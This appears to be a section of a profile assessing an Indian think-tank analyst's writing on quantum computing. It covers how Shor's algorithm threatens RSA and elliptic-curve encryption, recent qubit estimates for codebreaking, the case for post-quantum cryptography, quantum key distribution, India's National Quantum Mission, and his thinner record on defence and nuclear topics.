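On quantum technology, Tripathi mainly argues that governments should replace today's public-key encryption before anyone builds a computer that can break it. He has published at least nine pieces on quantum technology since December 2023. His defence writing is mostly short essays on particular technologies. There is very little on record by him about nuclear energy, although ORF lists it as one of his fields.

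His most recent quantum piece is "Quantum Codebreaking Moves One Step Forward", his chapter in *Energy and Tech*. ORF (2026) published that quarterly issue in July, two months before the ORF Middle East version.

### How a quantum computer would break encryption

Public-key encryption lets two people who have never met exchange secrets. Each has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key, which unlocks it. In RSA, the best-known scheme, the public key contains a very large number, N, made by multiplying two primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. In RSA-2048, N has 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits, and no known method lets an ordinary computer factor it in a useful time.

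In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to do it, by turning factoring into a search for a repeating pattern:

1. Pick a number *a* that shares no factor with N. Divide *a*, *a*², *a*³ and so on by N, and note the remainders.
2. The remainders eventually repeat. Call the length of the cycle *r*.
3. If *r* is even, N divides *a*^*r* − 1, which equals (*a*^(*r*/2) − 1) × (*a*^(*r*/2) + 1). Each bracket usually shares one of the primes with N, and ordinary arithmetic extracts it quickly. If that fails, start again with another *a*.

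If N = 15 and *a* = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so *r* is 4. Since 7² is 49, the brackets are 48 and 50, which share the factors 3 and 5 respectively with 15.

When N has 617 digits, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. It prepares a superposition of a vast number of exponents, computes their remainders together and makes them interfere like waves, so that a measurement probably gives a number from which *r* can be calculated. A version of this method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC), a newer scheme with shorter keys.

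Shor's algorithm threatens public-key encryption but not symmetric encryption, in which both sides share one secret key. *Quantum Communication and Encryption* (Tripathi, 2025), an Occasional Paper, explains the difference between the two kinds but also says that a large quantum computer could break "most current encryption protocols in a matter of seconds". The estimate of "seconds" is also wrong, at least for any machine designed so far. In his 2026 chapter, Tripathi more carefully limits the threat to public-key schemes.

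### A design with 10,000 qubits

Qubits lose their information easily when they interact with their surroundings. Engineers deal with this by spreading each reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly runs checks that reveal errors without revealing the data, and an ordinary computer works out the corrections. Adding physical qubits helps only if their error rate is below a threshold. Google's Willow chip got below that threshold in 2024, which Tripathi calls a major milestone.

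The standard method can use hundreds of physical qubits for each logical one, so estimates for breaking RSA-2048 were long in the millions of physical qubits. The result Tripathi calls particularly important lowers these estimates sharply. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed a computer made of neutral atoms held in place by laser beams. The lasers can also move the atoms so that distant qubits can interact, which makes denser error-correcting codes practical. One of their codes stores 1,224 logical qubits in 4,350 physical ones, or fewer than four per logical qubit.

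A smaller machine takes longer, because it has to do most of its operations one after another:

| Encryption | Physical qubits | Estimated time to break one key |
|---|---|---|
| ECC-256 | 11,961 | about 264 days |
| ECC-256 | about 26,000 | 10 days |
| RSA-2048 | 13,255 | decades |
| RSA-2048 | about 102,000 | 97 days |

Tripathi reports that breaking ECC-256 would take 10,000 qubits and breaking RSA-2048 would take 100,000, but he doesn't report how long each attack would take. He is comparing a slow design for ECC-256 with the fastest design for RSA-2048, so RSA appears to require a machine ten times larger. Machines of nearly the same size could attack either, but the attack on RSA would take about a hundred times as long.

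Nobody has built such a computer. According to Cain and colleagues, neutral-atom systems have run error-corrected operations on up to 500 qubits, and a separate experiment trapped 6,100 atoms but did no computing with them. The design assumes that each round of error checks takes a millisecond, but a recent experiment needed several. The two fastest versions also rely on doing many operations in parallel, and the researchers call those estimates preliminary. Tripathi credits the work to the California Institute of Technology, but all nine researchers also list Oratomic, a company in Pasadena, as an affiliation, so they may have a commercial interest in the approach.

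The result still matters because, until recently, the best estimate for breaking RSA-2048 with a conventional layout was a million qubits running for a week. In February 2026 the Australian start-up Iceberg Quantum, which Tripathi also cites, reduced the estimate to about 98,000 qubits, which would take a month on hardware that runs its checks a thousand times faster than the atomic design. The smallest useful codebreaker would now need about 20 to 25 times as many qubits as the largest error-corrected atomic machine has.

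Tripathi's forecasts for quantum computing have varied. In his December 2023 essay he wrote both that quantum computers were "poised to become a reality by the end of the decade" and that an ideal one was at least a decade away. In June 2025 he thought practical machines were "likely decades away". A year later he wrote that fault-tolerant computers, which keep errors under control throughout a long calculation, could arrive sooner than expected if current trends continue. The latest view fits the evidence best. However, he also says such computers will have "millions of logical qubits", far more than codebreaking needs, since Cain and colleagues' memory codes hold fewer than 1,500 logical qubits.

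He treats progress in quantum computing as uncertain. Companies use different benchmarks, so their claims are hard to compare, and he hopes that a testing programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, will help. Each kind of hardware also has a weakness. Superconducting qubits need an ordinary computer to diagnose errors within about ten microseconds, while neutral atoms and trapped ions are easier to scale up but slower. AI may help with the diagnosis, and he cites Google's AlphaQubit, which was built for this.

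### Replacing today's encryption

The replacement is post-quantum cryptography (PQC), which runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers don't seem able to solve quickly. Most of the leading schemes use lattices, which are regular grids of points. The problem is finding the grid point nearest to a random location, which Tripathi compares to finding the nearest tree in a forest. This is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in hundreds.

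He argued for an early switch to post-quantum cryptography in "Post-Quantum Cryptography: The Lynchpin of Future Cybersecurity", which ORF published on 4 December 2023. Spies can steal encrypted files now and decrypt them years later with a quantum computer, so any secret that has to last is already at risk. His 2025 paper cites the precedent of Venona, an American project that began in 1943 and spent 37 years decoding Soviet messages.

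This argument is sound, and it doesn't depend on an exact date for the first codebreaking machine. Two of the essay's supporting claims are weaker: that a perfect quantum computer would break RSA-2048 within ten seconds, and that quantum annealers are a reason for urgency. Annealers are specialised machines that already exist and can treat factoring as an optimisation problem, but they have factored only small numbers, and nobody has shown that they can break RSA-2048.

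When he wrote the essay, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published drafts of three PQC standards, which it finalised in August 2024. In his 2025 paper, Tripathi complains that countries still lack a common standard and recommends NIST's as a starting point for India. In February 2026 an Indian government task force issued a roadmap that adopts NIST's algorithms and sets strict timelines for critical infrastructure, according to DT Next.

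In the 2026 chapter, Tripathi says most countries aim to finish the switch by 2035, and that the Global South must do the same or risk coercion by states with quantum computers. But upgrading in 2035 would not protect a file stolen in 2034 that has to stay secret until 2050. Governments therefore need to move their longest-lived secrets first, though Tripathi doesn't spell out this order. He warns that lattice schemes are relatively new and that someone may yet break them. One safeguard is to combine old and new encryption, though he notes that this can give attackers more places to try.

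### Where India should specialise, and with whom

Tripathi accepts that developing countries can't afford to explore every kind of quantum hardware. He suggests that India use its large software workforce to work on error correction, accessing real machines through cloud services such as IBM's Qiskit. Cain and colleagues' paper partly supports him by showing how much researchers can contribute through theory alone. But good error-correcting codes depend on the hardware, and theirs works because atoms can move. Relying on an American company for access would also expose Indian researchers to the export controls he worries about.

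His advice on partners has changed. In 2025 he proposed that India plan the move to PQC through the Quad, its grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia. In 2026 he recommended a formal quantum framework under BRICS and said the Global South should seek Chinese help "regardless of existing geopolitical realities and tensions". His reason is that China has one of the few well-established supply chains for quantum equipment and has set up quantum-encrypted links with Russia and South Africa. He also suggested Finland, Spain and Canada as partners.

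Working with both groups fits his support for strategic autonomy, and the 2026 chapter addresses the whole Global South, not just India. But in 2023 he named the "constant threat posed by China" as a reason to adopt PQC quickly. India could buy Chinese crystals or detectors for research without relying on Chinese equipment to protect its secrets, but he doesn't draw that distinction.

### Quantum keys and the National Quantum Mission

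The 2025 paper compares PQC with quantum key distribution (QKD), which protects keys with physics instead of mathematics. The sender transmits a random key as single particles of light. An eavesdropper can't copy them without disturbing some, so the two sides compare a sample and measure the error rate. If the rate is higher than normal noise would explain, they discard the key and start again. Otherwise, they use it to encrypt an ordinary message.

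Quantum key distribution (QKD) needs special hardware, and its signals fade over distance, so Tripathi treats it as a long-term project and post-quantum cryptography (PQC), which is software, as the short-term answer. He advises start-ups with little money to work on PQC. The paper's physics is less reliable on entanglement, a link between particles that makes their measurements match. He says quantum teleportation sends information instantaneously, but the receiver can't recover the information without also getting an ordinary message, which travels no faster than light.

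India's main quantum programme is the National Quantum Mission. The Cabinet approved it on 19 April 2023, with INR 6,003.65 crore (about $750 million) to spend by 2031, according to the Department of Science and Technology's *National Quantum Mission (NQM)* page. Four hubs lead the work on computing, communication, sensing and materials. One goal is to build a computer with 50 to 1,000 physical qubits within eight years. A machine at the top of that range would be useful for research, but it would have less than a tenth of the qubits needed to break a key with the method of Cain and colleagues.

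The Mission also plans quantum-secured links between Indian cities over 2,000 km. China already has a line of about that length between Beijing and Shanghai, while the longest Indian fibre result in Tripathi's paper is 380 km, from IIT Delhi in 2023. He wants the Mission to build shared test sites, train more specialists and help laboratories turn research into products. Private money is scarce, and he counts only two Indian companies among the fewer than 100 quantum communication start-ups worldwide in 2023. The Mission's first report also says that India needs more private investment and better quantum security, according to Physics World. The report lists error-correction algorithms among the country's research interests, which supports his choice of speciality.

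### Defence technology

Tripathi also gives his most detailed advice to the armed forces in the 2025 paper. He thinks QKD is currently most useful to the military and critical infrastructure, and that the government should concentrate its QKD spending there. He wants the Mission's hubs to work directly with the armed forces and with two defence innovation schemes, the Technology Development Fund and Innovations for Defence Excellence. His example is an agreement between the Indian Navy and one of the participating institutes to develop secure communications at sea.

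Closer cooperation makes sense because the Army has had its own quantum laboratory at Mhow since 2021. The case for military QKD is more doubtful. America's National Security Agency advises against using it to protect national security systems, partly because QKD can't by itself confirm the other party's identity. Tripathi mentions this weakness and the risk of attacks that exploit flaws in the equipment, but doesn't explain why they matter less for the military. PQC is cheaper and can also authenticate users.

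His other defence essays cover more conventional equipment, such as laser weapons. "Additive manufacturing in India" appeared on 14 December 2023, and the Hindi edition of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) carried his essay on emerging technologies in the Indian armed forces on 22 July 2024. ORF also lists "The application of emerging technologies in Maritime Domain Awareness", about tracking activity at sea, published on 9 November 2024. These titles show the range of his defence writing but not what he recommends, so his clearest proposals for military technology are the quantum ones and the dedicated chip foundry in his semiconductor study.

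### Nuclear energy and security

The only clear example of Tripathi's writing on nuclear energy is his essay on a fast breeder reactor, which ORF had published by about autumn 2024. A fast breeder makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. India has long planned to build such reactors to stretch its limited uranium and eventually use its large thorium reserves.

The CBRN chapter he wrote with Ajaykumar also touches on nuclear hazards. "Why quantum technology may hold the key to alternative energy" (2 March 2024) is about energy, but its title doesn't mention nuclear power.

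In mid-November 2025, ORF's nuclear security page listed 497 items. Tripathi wrote none of the newest 28, which went back to February. Two of those 28 combine nuclear security with quantum technology and could easily be mistaken for his. Kavya Wadhwa wrote "Nuclear Security at Risk: Quantum Computing's Silent Attack", and Ajaykumar wrote a Hindi essay on quantum communication and AI in nuclear command. Tripathi's views on India's nuclear arsenal, nuclear testing and private investment in reactors are undocumented, though his colleagues covered all three topics that year.
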